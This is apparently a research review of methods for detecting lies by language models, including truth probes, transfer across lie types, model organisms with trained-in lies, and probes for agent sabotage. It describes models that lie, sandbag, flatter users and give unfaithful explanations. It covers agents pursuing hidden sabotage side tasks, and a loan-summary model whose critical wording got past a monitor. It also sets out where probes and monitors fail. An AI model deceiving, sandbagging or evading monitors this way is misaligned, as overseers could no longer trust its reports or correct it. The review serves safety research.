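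The last row comes from a test in which, for example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and the two possible replies are "(13)" and "[11]". Both probes almost always ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful. This may help explain the near-chance scores on the expectation-inverted dataset, where the false statements were also the ones that followed instructions. When von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the instruction required a false answer, their probe scored 0.976 on the test in the second row. Training on falsehoods can therefore be enough to detect lies in role-play if the examples separate truth from instruction-following.

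#### Good scores on honest cases

Jayabahu isolated the same ambiguity in a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

The near-zero score in the first section came from a probe trained only on allies and tested on rivals. The model was a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to always lie to rivals. A probe trained on both groups scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still readable from them. However, this probe had about twice as much training data, and the model may simply have kept a copy of the bit from its prompt.

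In a second experiment, Jayabahu applied two truth probes to Llama 3.1 8B under the same instructions. Both were perfectly accurate on honest answers to allies. On the same set of answers to rivals, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. A developer who tested these probes only on honest behaviour would have no way to choose between them.

#### Lies that nobody staged

These tests use instructions, characters or games to produce falsehoods. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies falsehoods that arise from a developer's ordinary training. Qwen3 models often deny well-documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they occasionally state these facts, so they must have at least some of the knowledge.

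The probes were trained on 306 pairs of examples. In the pair the paper prints, the assistant makes the same true statement about blue whales after a request for accurate information and after a request for inaccurate information. The probes therefore learned from the instruction rather than from a difference in the truth of the reply. They still helped classify the censored models' answers. In the smaller of two models, the probe did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answer as though another model had written it, but in the larger model it did worse.

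This is encouraging, with two reservations. Casademunt and colleagues chose the wording of the instructions partly by testing probes on a few development questions about censored topics, so the target task influenced the choice. They also labelled whole answers by factual accuracy, which doesn't separate lies from honest mistakes, and a model that knows some suppressed facts may be sincerely wrong about others.

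### Deception without a false statement

A perfect lie detector would still miss deception that uses only true statements. In an American perjury case, an examiner asked a witness named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

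*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested whether models can mislead with true statements and whether truth probes detect it. Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. For example, the misleading truth for a question about a hippopotamus's diet is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey.

In the first experiment, models had to deceive without lying by choosing one of the three replies. With two worked examples in the prompt, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading truth for 74 questions and Llama 3.1 8B for 67. Without the examples, the counts fell to 50 and 34. Mistral 7B chose it for only 22 questions even with the examples, and usually chose the honest answer. At least some small models can select a misleading truth on request, although choosing one from a list is much easier than inventing one.

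The second experiment used two versions of a truth probe, one trained and tested on statements alone and the other on statements that followed a question in a short dialogue. The table shows the share of each type of reply that the probes flagged.

| Model | Probe's input | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
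| Mistral 7B | Statement | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statement | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The statement probes flagged misleading truths much less often than lies, as Berger predicted. But they still flagged about half of the misleading truths, which is odd because the probes were not given the questions, and a sentence about African predators isn't misleading on its own. One possible reason is that Berger wrote all the misleading replies by hand, while many of the other replies came from the same dataset as the probes' training statements. The probes may have reacted to unfamiliar or vague sentences.

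Adding the question made misleading truths easier to catch and reduced false alarms. Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may detect deceptiveness as well as falsity. They could also be detecting that a reply doesn't answer the question, which would explain why Mistral's probe flagged misleading truths more often than lies. Honest but irrelevant replies would help separate these explanations, but Berger's dataset has none. In this experiment, the models read the replies but didn't write them, so the probes had no deceptive plan to detect.

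Truth probes are even less suited to detecting other forms of deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes fabrication from omission and from misleading presentation, such as selective evidence. An agent that leaves a failed test out of its report has produced no false sentence for the probe to score. Berger proposes that future probes compare the model's representation of what is true with its representation of what the listener believes. Such a probe could in principle detect lies, misleading truths and omissions, but Berger doesn't build one.

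### Lies and honest mistakes in the same model

The cleanest way to separate lying from error would be to run both kinds of probe on similar falsehoods from one model, some asserted by mistake and some as lies. Few studies have run a test close to this. Moustafa and colleagues note that earlier honesty benchmarks often conflated a lack of knowledge with deception. Benchmarks that do so can't provide this comparison.

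*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) makes a related comparison using Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. In one of the Liars' Bench datasets, models sometimes deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question that they can answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, 78 of the lies and 112 of the honest replies are the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," so a probe can't separate them by their wording.

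Al Zami and colleagues built a direction in activation space without using any lies the models had told. They took 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denials of knowing the answer into the model's reply after every question. They then subtracted the average activation for unanswerable questions from the average for answerable ones. The resulting direction should measure whether the model knows the answer it denies knowing.

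The knowledge direction separated lies from identical honest denials better than the range of 1,000 random directions on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. The answerable and unanswerable questions also differed in subject and form, and a classifier could tell them apart from their text alone 95% of the time. With a second set of matched questions, this fell to 86%, and a direction built from that set met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

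An uncertainty probe's output has to be interpreted the opposite way when a model claims not to know something. High uncertainty suggests an error in "The capital is Sydney", but it suggests honesty in "I don't know the capital", which is a lie if the model is sure of the answer. Uncertainty can therefore help to catch false claims of ignorance, but only if the monitor first identifies the reply as a claim of ignorance.

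However, an honest "I don't know" is a true statement, so this experiment compares lies with truths, not mistakes. The same is true of Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison of two models that deny having a hidden goal, because the honest model really doesn't have one. Neither experiment shows whether a lie detector would also flag sincere mistakes.

Models make sincere mistakes about themselves as well as about the world. Cooney asked several models yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly answered yes to 3 of 11, including whether its training had taught it to underperform on certain evaluations. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered yes to 6. These false confessions are probably honest errors, though nobody established what the models believed. If a detector flagged them as lies, an investigator would look for a motive that doesn't exist.

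Researchers already have much of what they need for the missing test. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) asks a customer-service model a neutral question about whether a customer is owed something, such as a refund, before giving it a business reason to deny the claim. The deception score includes only cases where the model first answers correctly that the customer is owed something. The cases where it wrongly answers that nothing is owed could supply honest errors of the same kind, from the same model and about the same policies.

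Even if a detector passed this test, other monitors would be needed to catch a model that does harm while believing it is being honest. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that a probe trained on honest and dishonest self-descriptions measures whether the model believes it is being honest, not whether its behaviour is helpful.

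## Does a detector trained on one kind of lie catch another?

A detector trained on one kind of lie usually catches other lies that look similar, but does much worse on the rest. Some probes even rank a new kind of lie as more honest than the truth. The truth probes in the previous section might have failed because they were trained on statements rather than on lies a model had told. Several researchers have since trained detectors on real lies by language models, and most of them also found that the detectors did poorly on different kinds of lies.

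### Collecting different kinds of lies

Hopkins and colleagues, who worked partly through a fellowship at Anthropic, suspected that earlier detectors had failed because they were trained on off-policy data. They therefore had open-weight models tell their own lies in 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

Like Ren and colleagues, they compared a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure, such as an assigned role or a threat. If the second answer contradicted the first, it became a candidate lie. A follow-up challenge ("Are you sure?") tested whether the model would stand by it. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates, with access to the correct answers, to remove borderline cases. The main kinds of lie were:

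| Kind of lie | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual lie | As a family's spokesperson, the model denies a criminal conviction that it confirms when asked plainly |
| Sandbagging | Under threat of shutdown if its chess rating gets too high, the model plays the worse of two moves |
| Unfaithful explanation | The model picks a wrong answer because a star marks it, then gives a reason that doesn't mention the star |
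| Role-play | As a drug company's media specialist, the model blames a recall on packaging instead of contamination |
| Sycophancy | The model gives up its own answer to agree with a user's mistake |
| Self-sycophancy | The model defends a claim because it appears to be its own earlier output |

The labels are more reliable for some kinds of lie than for others. A human annotator checked about ten examples of most kinds, and GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all the sycophancy examples and 80% of the factual lies, but only 70% of the unfaithful explanations.

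### Training on half the kinds

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript followed by a question such as "Did you lie?" and answer A for yes or B for no. They trained each detector on about 5,000 examples from half the kinds of lie and tested it on the other half.

Training raised the detector's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On new kinds of lie, AUROC stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model with a suitable prompt. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither further training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

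These detectors are fine-tuned copies of the model that told the lie, not linear probes. Fine-tuning changes how the model processes the transcript and can adjust far more weights than a probe has. The detector also has to turn whatever it finds into an answer about its own honesty. It receives only text, but because it is a copy of the model, it probably recomputes much of the same internal state as it reads.

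Despite the poor transfer, a model's activations might still contain a common signal for lying that a probe could find even though fine-tuning missed it. Hopkins and colleagues leave that possibility open, but the result counts against their original suspicion, since training on the models' own lies wasn't enough to make a detector general.

Detectors transferred much better between some kinds of lie than others. A detector trained on a model falsely denying it could handle ASCII art worked well on chess sandbagging, and detectors trained on one form of sycophancy did reasonably well on other forms. But detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie could barely detect sandbagging.

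Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories did. This explains the failure to transfer between factual lies and role-play less well, because the model speaks as a public relations representative in their published examples of both. One example involves a real criminal conviction that the model learned about in training, while the other involves a drug company's recall that exists only in the prompt. A detector that checks assertions against general knowledge could therefore check only the claim about the conviction. This explanation is untested.

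### Three explanations for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues' first explanation is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the star example, one process may follow the star while another writes an explanation from the content of the question. If the two don't exchange information, the model isn't hiding anything, and training couldn't teach it to report the cause.

As evidence, they point out that models were better at judging whether another AI had lied in a transcript than whether they themselves had. They also mention another possible explanation, that a model in the middle of a role-play may avoid admitting a lie because that would break character, which isn't an issue when the question is about another AI. If lack of access is the cause, it is mainly a problem for detectors that rely on self-report. A probe could still pick up the star's influence if the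 activations record it.

The second explanation is that some of the responses labelled as lies were reflexes, with no intent to deceive. Smith and colleagues give the example of an opossum, which misleads predators without planning to. A model that is unsure of its answer might likewise change it just because of how the user worded the prompt. A detector trained on such cases would learn to recognise agreement rather than deceit. GPT-5 changed 46% of the self-sycophancy labels when it reviewed them, which is good evidence that the labels were unreliable but doesn't show that the remaining cases were reflexes.

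Finally, a change of context may change what the model believes. A model playing a company's representative might believe the company's version of events while playing the part. Its answers in and out of character would then contradict each other without either being a lie, and the detector would learn to recognise the change of context. This would explain why training on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play, but the difference in where the truth comes from would also explain it. Separating the two explanations would require measuring what the model believes while in character.

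Under any of these explanations, a detector could score 0.95 on familiar lies by recognising the setting. In the published chess example, the system prompt describes a strong player in the honest version and contains a threat to delete the model's weights in the dishonest one, so a detector could easily tell them apart without using the chess move.

### Probes that get new lies backwards

Probes have the same problem. After the lie-detection contest described earlier, EleutherAI ran its fixed probes on 28 datasets (6,168 examples) covering factual lies, secret-keeping, false denials of knowledge, sandbagging, hidden traits and agents that conceal what they have done. It had trained most of its probes on the contest's development data, which were largely short factual falsehoods such as "Panama City is the name of a country."

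Each of the five linear probes worked very well on some datasets but did worse than chance on at least one, by a statistically significant margin.

Luck is a poor explanation for scores below 0.5 from probes that did very well on other datasets, and EleutherAI found several cases in which deceptive examples systematically scored lower than honest ones. EleutherAI thinks the probes detect real signals associated with lying in particular settings, and that the role of those signals changes with the context. Still, a few scores below 0.5 are unsurprising across 28 datasets, because a probe with no signal would fall below 0.5 about half the time and might pass a conventional significance test for inversion once by luck. The collection also includes hallucinations, which a lie detector arguably shouldn't flag.

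EleutherAI's final white-box entry used only one linear probe, and applied it only to transcripts that contained tool use and no factual claims its text-based judge could check. This entry averaged an AUROC of 0.945 on the validation sets, against 0.926 for the group's text-only entry. The probe may not account for all of this small gain, because the white-box entry also asked the monitored model to evaluate its own transcript.

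Moustafa and colleagues ran a more controlled test that varied the kind of lie in the training data. The table gives results for a logistic probe that reads Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) and was trained on fabrications, then tested on four kinds of lie from Liars' Bench. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the test dataset, using activations from the deeper layer, taken after a follow-up question.

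| Test lies | Earlier layer | Deeper layer | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a falsehood about the model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous subject | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The third row shows that an inversion would be hard to predict. The same method produces a weak but useful probe at one layer and a misleading one at another, and a developer who had only fabrications to test on wouldn't find out which one they had.

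Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three kinds. Omission was the best training data for detecting denials of hazardous knowledge, while exaggeration or fabrication was best for the first row, depending on the layer. The full mixture was not the best on any test. But it held only 1,000 examples, with fewer of each kind than the single-type sets, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a larger mixture would help.

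They call the near-total inversion in the last row "anti-transfer", and suggest that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. That explanation seems too general. In Gemma 2 27B, a logistic probe trained on all three kinds scored 0.35 on the same denials, and a probe that allowed for interactions between features scored 0.54. Liars' Bench itself reports 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B, so the inversion occurs in more than one model, but its strength varies a great deal.

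#### From role-play to sandbagging

A single researcher found another inversion in 2026. In five small Llama and Gemma models (1 to 9 billion parameters), probes trained on deceptive role-play had an AUROC of 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The study used dialogues published by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

All five results agree, but they are weak evidence about how a large model represents its own lies. Llama 3.3 70B wrote every response, and the small models only read them. A model with a billion parameters may be unable to detect whether a larger model gave a wrong answer on purpose.

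The sandbagging data also have a serious confounder. Most sandbagged answers were to questions about hazardous subjects, while most honest ones were to ordinary exam questions. Knowing only which question set an item came from is enough to tell sandbagged answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.946. This may be why a probe trained on the sandbagging data scored at least 0.99 on held-out examples even in the smallest model.

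The choice of tokens mattered too. In a follow-up on Llama 3.2 3B, the role-play probe scored 0.221 when it averaged activations over the whole response. A probe trained and tested on only the last four tokens scored 0.577. The inversion therefore depends on how the researcher built the probe.

Still, sandbagging was also the kind of lie that Hopkins and colleagues' detectors missed most often. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also reports failures to transfer between other domains of deception. Its abstract attributes these failures to the geometry of the representations, not to a mismatch between layers.

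### Cases where transfer worked

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports much better results for Llama 3.1 70B. One set of prompts instructed the model to deceive, while the other used scenarios that only gave it an incentive to. The deception in both consisted of fabrications and omissions.

Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. The 0.918 may be slightly too high, since it comes from the combination of token positions that worked best.

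Luikham offers two possible reasons for the asymmetry. Spontaneous deception may leave fainter traces, so a probe that detects them can also detect more obvious ones. Or the noisier labels for spontaneous deception, which came from a language model's judgement, may have kept the probe from relying on quirks of the setting.

The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception, measured over the tokens of the replies, had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected for random directions. Luikham also tested whether a direction from one setting could change behaviour in the other, using directions taken from the last token of the prompt. Adding the instructed fabrication direction to the model's activations on the spontaneous prompts raised a judge's average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100. But the two settings' fabrication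 directions were almost unrelated at that token, with a cosine similarity of 0.05, so the overlap found in the replies can't explain this effect.

The transfer between probes and the overlap in the replies are the best evidence in this group that different lies have something in common. However, Luikham's two datasets share a format in which every system prompt contains a scenario and a relevant fact, and every user question is about that fact. They differ mainly in whether the prompt asks for deception, so good transfer between them is compatible with Hopkins and colleagues' finding that surface similarity matters most.

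Transfer was also much worse for a probe that classified the kind of deception. After training on instructed deception, it correctly classified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with over 99% of honest answers. The results come from one researcher's work on one model, with few examples of spontaneous fabrication.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found transfer between sycophancy and factual falsehoods. Probes trained on sycophancy scored 0.83 to 0.85 on false statements in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and 0.61 in one with 1.5 billion. In twelve models, many of the same attention heads responded most strongly in both tasks. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but hardly changed the model's accuracy at judging facts.

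This result is compatible with that of Ying and colleagues, whose truth probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, because the two studies labelled different things. Ying and colleagues' labels depended on what the model did. To find the sycophancy direction, Pandey compared prompts in which the user states a wrong answer with prompts in which the user states a right one, and read the activations before the model replied. The resulting probe can succeed by detecting that the user's claim is false, whether or not the model then goes along with it.

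So Pandey's transfer is largely from false claims in one format to false claims in another, and truth probes can often transfer this way. Pandey also trained two models to be less sycophantic, which reduced the behaviour by 93% in one and 46% in the other, yet the probes' transfer scores moved by less than 0.03. We would expect this if the probes detect the user's mistake rather than the model's decision to agree with it.

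When users expressed opinions with no factual answer, the direction for agreement was almost at right angles to the direction for factual correctness. A probe trained on factual sycophancy would therefore probably miss a model that flatters a user's political opinions. Pandey doesn't propose these probes as monitors, and estimates that a deployed monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9 with few false alarms.

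### One probe for each threat

If lies differ this much, developers could train a separate probe for each kind of deception they worry about instead of looking for a universal detector. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues recommend this in *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All*.

Natarajan and colleagues start from the instruction-pair probe that Apollo Research introduced in 2025. The model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and its reply is the same statement of fact in both cases. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. It ignores the last five tokens so that it can't learn simply from whether the finished statement is true. They report that Apollo's probe transferred surprisingly well, with an AUROC above 0.96 on sandbagging and on concealing insider trading.

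Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction, statements, tokens and layer. The instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer, statements and tokens each accounted for less than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction accounted for 71.0%.

These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The Gemma experiment covered only three layers and used only simple facts as training statements, whereas the instructions differed considerably. The result shows that the instruction is worth choosing carefully, but not that the other choices are unimportant in general.

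They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including evasion, bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The table compares Apollo's default instructions with the best targeted instructions on five of those datasets.

| Test lies | Default instructions | Best targeted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
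| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Across all ten datasets, the default probe averaged 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, averaged 0.721. Picking the best targeted probe for each dataset gave an average of 0.797.

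That last figure is optimistic because the researchers picked each winning probe using the same data they scored it on. But the differences between probes are partly real. When the researchers picked the best of the 16 probes on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

An operator, though, has to choose a probe before seeing any labelled lies. To simulate this, Natarajan and colleagues generated a test dataset for each of the 16 types of lie. The probe designed for a type beat the default in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. Choosing a probe for the expected type of lie therefore helps, but in half the cases several probes designed for other types did better.

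The 16 types may also not all be distinct. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, so these six behaved almost like one probe. Only the counterfeit probe was distinct from all the others.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that their probes detect the intent to deceive, because the same statement follows both instructions. But the two instructions differ in more than intent. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that this probe may treat an answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie and the model tells the truth. A probe trained on instructions for overt lies classified the answer correctly.

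Even the best-matched probe detects some threats poorly. It scored 0.657 on sandbagging, while probes trained on examples from the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Careful wording recovers only part of the performance that labelled examples of the right lie can provide, and a set of specialised probes covers only the threats its designers anticipated. The case for specialising also rests on probes with narrow training data, whereas a single probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 28 families of falsehoods transferred to sabotage.

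## Do detectors trained on staged lies catch trained-in lies and sabotage?

Probes trained on staged lies can catch most of an agent's sabotage, at least when the agent has been told to commit it. They are much less reliable on lies that a model tells because of its training. Nearly all the lies in the previous section were prompted by an instruction, a role or an incentive in the prompt. Developers who worry about scheming are more concerned about goals that a model learned in training, which could lead it to lie when nothing in the prompt mentions the lie. Two groups tested detectors on trained-in lies in 2026, partly on the same models, and reported almost opposite results.

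### Prompted lies in 31 models

Cooney, Africa and Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, started with prompted lies. They took trivia questions that a model answers correctly when asked neutrally. They then asked each question under one of 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and again under one of 64 that encourage lying, through pressure, role-play or a direct order. They compared four detectors:

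- **Apollo probe:** the instruction-pair probe from the previous section.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** a new probe that asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at its yes-or-no answer. Its training lies are all about which country a famous city is in.
- **Unrelated questions:** a classifier that asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unconnected with the lie and uses the probabilities of its answers, without reading activations.
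- **Chain-of-thought judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the transcript, including the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied.

They fitted the first three separately on each model they tested, so the experiment tests whether a method of training detectors transfers between kinds of lie. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. The score depends on the threshold for flagging an answer, which they set so that each trained detector flagged 1% of ordinary assistant replies.

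Across 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's performance and a general capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71. For example, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.64 on Qwen3 4B and 0.95 on Gemma 4 31B. But on Kimi K2.6, the highest-ranked model, the Apollo probe scored only 0.84 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.73.

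Cooney sees the trend as some evidence that a model's internal representation of its own honesty becomes easier to read as the model improves. More capable models may also lie more cleanly when instructed to, which would make any detector look better. Replacing the Apollo probe's training data with Natarajan and colleagues' more varied instructions didn't help; the median across models fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

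### When a trained-in falsehood isn't a lie

Researchers study trained-in lies using model organisms, but the labels for these lies may be wrong. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to say that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still represents the sky as blue. But it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence automatically, without representing it as false. A lie detector should not flag the sentence in the last two cases, but a benchmark that labels them as lies will count this as a failure.

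Smith and colleagues argue that a single transcript usually can't show whether a model is trying to mislead or has only learned a response that gets results. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One way to tell is to see how it behaves when its owner is plainly sceptical, since a dog that keeps whining then is more likely to be repeating a learned response.

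A similar question arises for a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording without being aware of why. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say it would take further investigation to tell, so it isn't yet known whether a deception detector should flag the model's behaviour.

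They consider fine-tuned model organisms promising but think researchers still have to establish an organism's beliefs and motives, as they would for any other model. Cooney surveyed seven families of open-weight organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For three of the families, the creators had checked only that the behaviour occurred. One team had written that its sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging."

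In the best-supported family, each model was trained to assume either that the user is a man or that the user is a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. Even in this family, a model trained to assume the user is a woman treated the user as a man in 23% of new tests.

Prompted lies can be mislabeled too. In one Liars' Bench dataset, models choose wrong answers to hazardous questions that they answer correctly in harmless settings. Cooney checked the reference answers with a model, which disagreed with them for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest responses. If the reference answer is wrong, a response marked as a lie may be sincere. Mislabeling may therefore explain part of Moustafa and colleagues' poor results on lies of this kind.

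### Organisms with checked beliefs

Cooney and his co-authors therefore built their own organisms, one for each pairing of seven hidden behaviours with two closely related Qwen models of 27 billion parameters. They dropped one of the 14 because it didn't lie consistently enough, which left 13.

For each behaviour, they wrote a system prompt that described it and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its replies. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions under this prompt, along with ordinary trivia questions, and had another model edit the responses for consistency. They then deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on what remained. The fine-tuned model behaved as if it still had the instructions.

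To check for belief, they first kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. But fine-tuning had taught the organisms what to write in their reasoning, so they could write it without holding the belief. They also tested whether the belief affected tasks unlike the training questions. For example, an organism that denies knowing the user's gender might have to translate "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of such tests in the older Qwen model and 78% in the newer one. An organism that underperforms on maths questions in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of maths questions from outside its training data.

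This is better evidence of belief than earlier model organisms provided. But proving that a model believes what it denies already means detecting the lie by some other method, so a benchmark of verified lies can include only lies that are detectable in at least one way. These may be easier to detect than the lies a developer most needs to find.

### Detectors on trained-in lies

Three of the four detectors lost most of their balanced accuracy on trained-in lies. The table gives medians for the model organisms and for prompted lies from the models they were built from.

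| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe looks useless by balanced accuracy and mediocre by AUROC. It still tends to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold that suits ordinary replies is too high for these lies. For example, a detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.05 + 0.99)/2 = 0.52, however well its scores separate the two. Earlier, when Cooney repeated Apollo Research's role-play test and corrected an apparent error in how the released code set this probe's threshold, the share of lies caught fell from 96% to 73%.

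Fine-tuning may not be why the Apollo probe failed on the gender organisms. Cooney gave an ordinary Qwen model the organisms' system prompt, so that it told the same lies on instruction. The Apollo probe still failed, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on these prompted lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its drop on the gender organisms seems to come from the fine-tuning. The comparison covers only one type of hidden behaviour.

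The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained-in lies, well ahead of the others. Cooney acknowledges that this is partly an artefact of how the organisms were verified. The organisms were trained to spell out the secret in their reasoning, and the researchers threw out responses that didn't, so the test included only lies that were visible in the reasoning the judge read. Even so, the judge did worse than on prompted lies by the same two models, where it scored 0.95 and 0.97. It scored only 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering.

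Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that it has no hidden goal, but that they may be useful in an audit alongside other methods. The model organisms were trained to copy behaviour that a prompt had produced, so lies that emerge from ordinary training could be easier or harder to detect.

### A larger training set and larger probes

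Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to improve probes by giving them far more data and more capacity. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), consists mainly of contextual falsehoods, which contradict something established earlier in the transcript. For example, an assistant might report a successful test after a tool has returned an error. All other knowing falsehoods are introspective, meaning that nobody can label them without extra knowledge about the model. Labeling "I have no hidden goal", for instance, requires knowing whether the model that wrote it has one.

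Because contextual falsehoods are much cheaper to label, Hollinsworth and colleagues wanted to know whether probes trained on them would also detect introspective ones.

FIBS has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, split evenly between honest and false. In 19 of the families, which supply 76% of the transcripts, each conversation ends with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply. The original answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive. A probe can't succeed just by detecting that the earlier answer was false, because an honest admission of a lie counts as honest. The other families include deception games, lies told under pressure, and assistants that misreport what their tools returned.

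They trained four probes on activations from six layers. The parameter counts are for the largest Qwen model they tested, which has 397 billion parameters.

| Probe | What it reads | How it scores | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | The last token | Averages a logistic regression at each layer | About 25,000 |
| MLP ensemble | The last token | Averages a small neural network at each layer | 6.3 million |
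| EFC (early-fusion covariance) | All tokens in the final exchange | Joins the layers, then uses the average activation and how activations vary together across tokens | 3.2 million |
| Axial | All tokens in the final exchange | A small transformer that compares tokens, then layers | 7.3 million |

In most tests, they add a question about the model's behaviour and fill in the answer themselves, once with "Yes." and once with "No." The contrast score is

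contrast = s(lying answer) − s(truthful answer)

where s is the probe's score and the lying answer is the one a deceptive model would give. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both scores equally, such as an unusual topic.

### Sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of simulated workplaces in which an AI agent uses tools to do a job for a user. In some runs, the system prompt also orders the agent to complete a hidden side task. A language model marks the first step that serves the side task. That step and all later ones count as sabotage, while earlier steps and all steps of honest runs count as harmless.

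After each step, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" Once sabotage has begun, "No" is a false answer, so a falsehood detector can catch the agent even if it said nothing false before the question.

With the largest Qwen model as the agent, the strongest probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena. The best monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless BashArena steps, the EFC probe caught 73% of sabotage steps and the best text monitor by AUROC, Claude Haiku 5.5, caught 35%. These thresholds were set on the test data, so the rates may differ in deployment.

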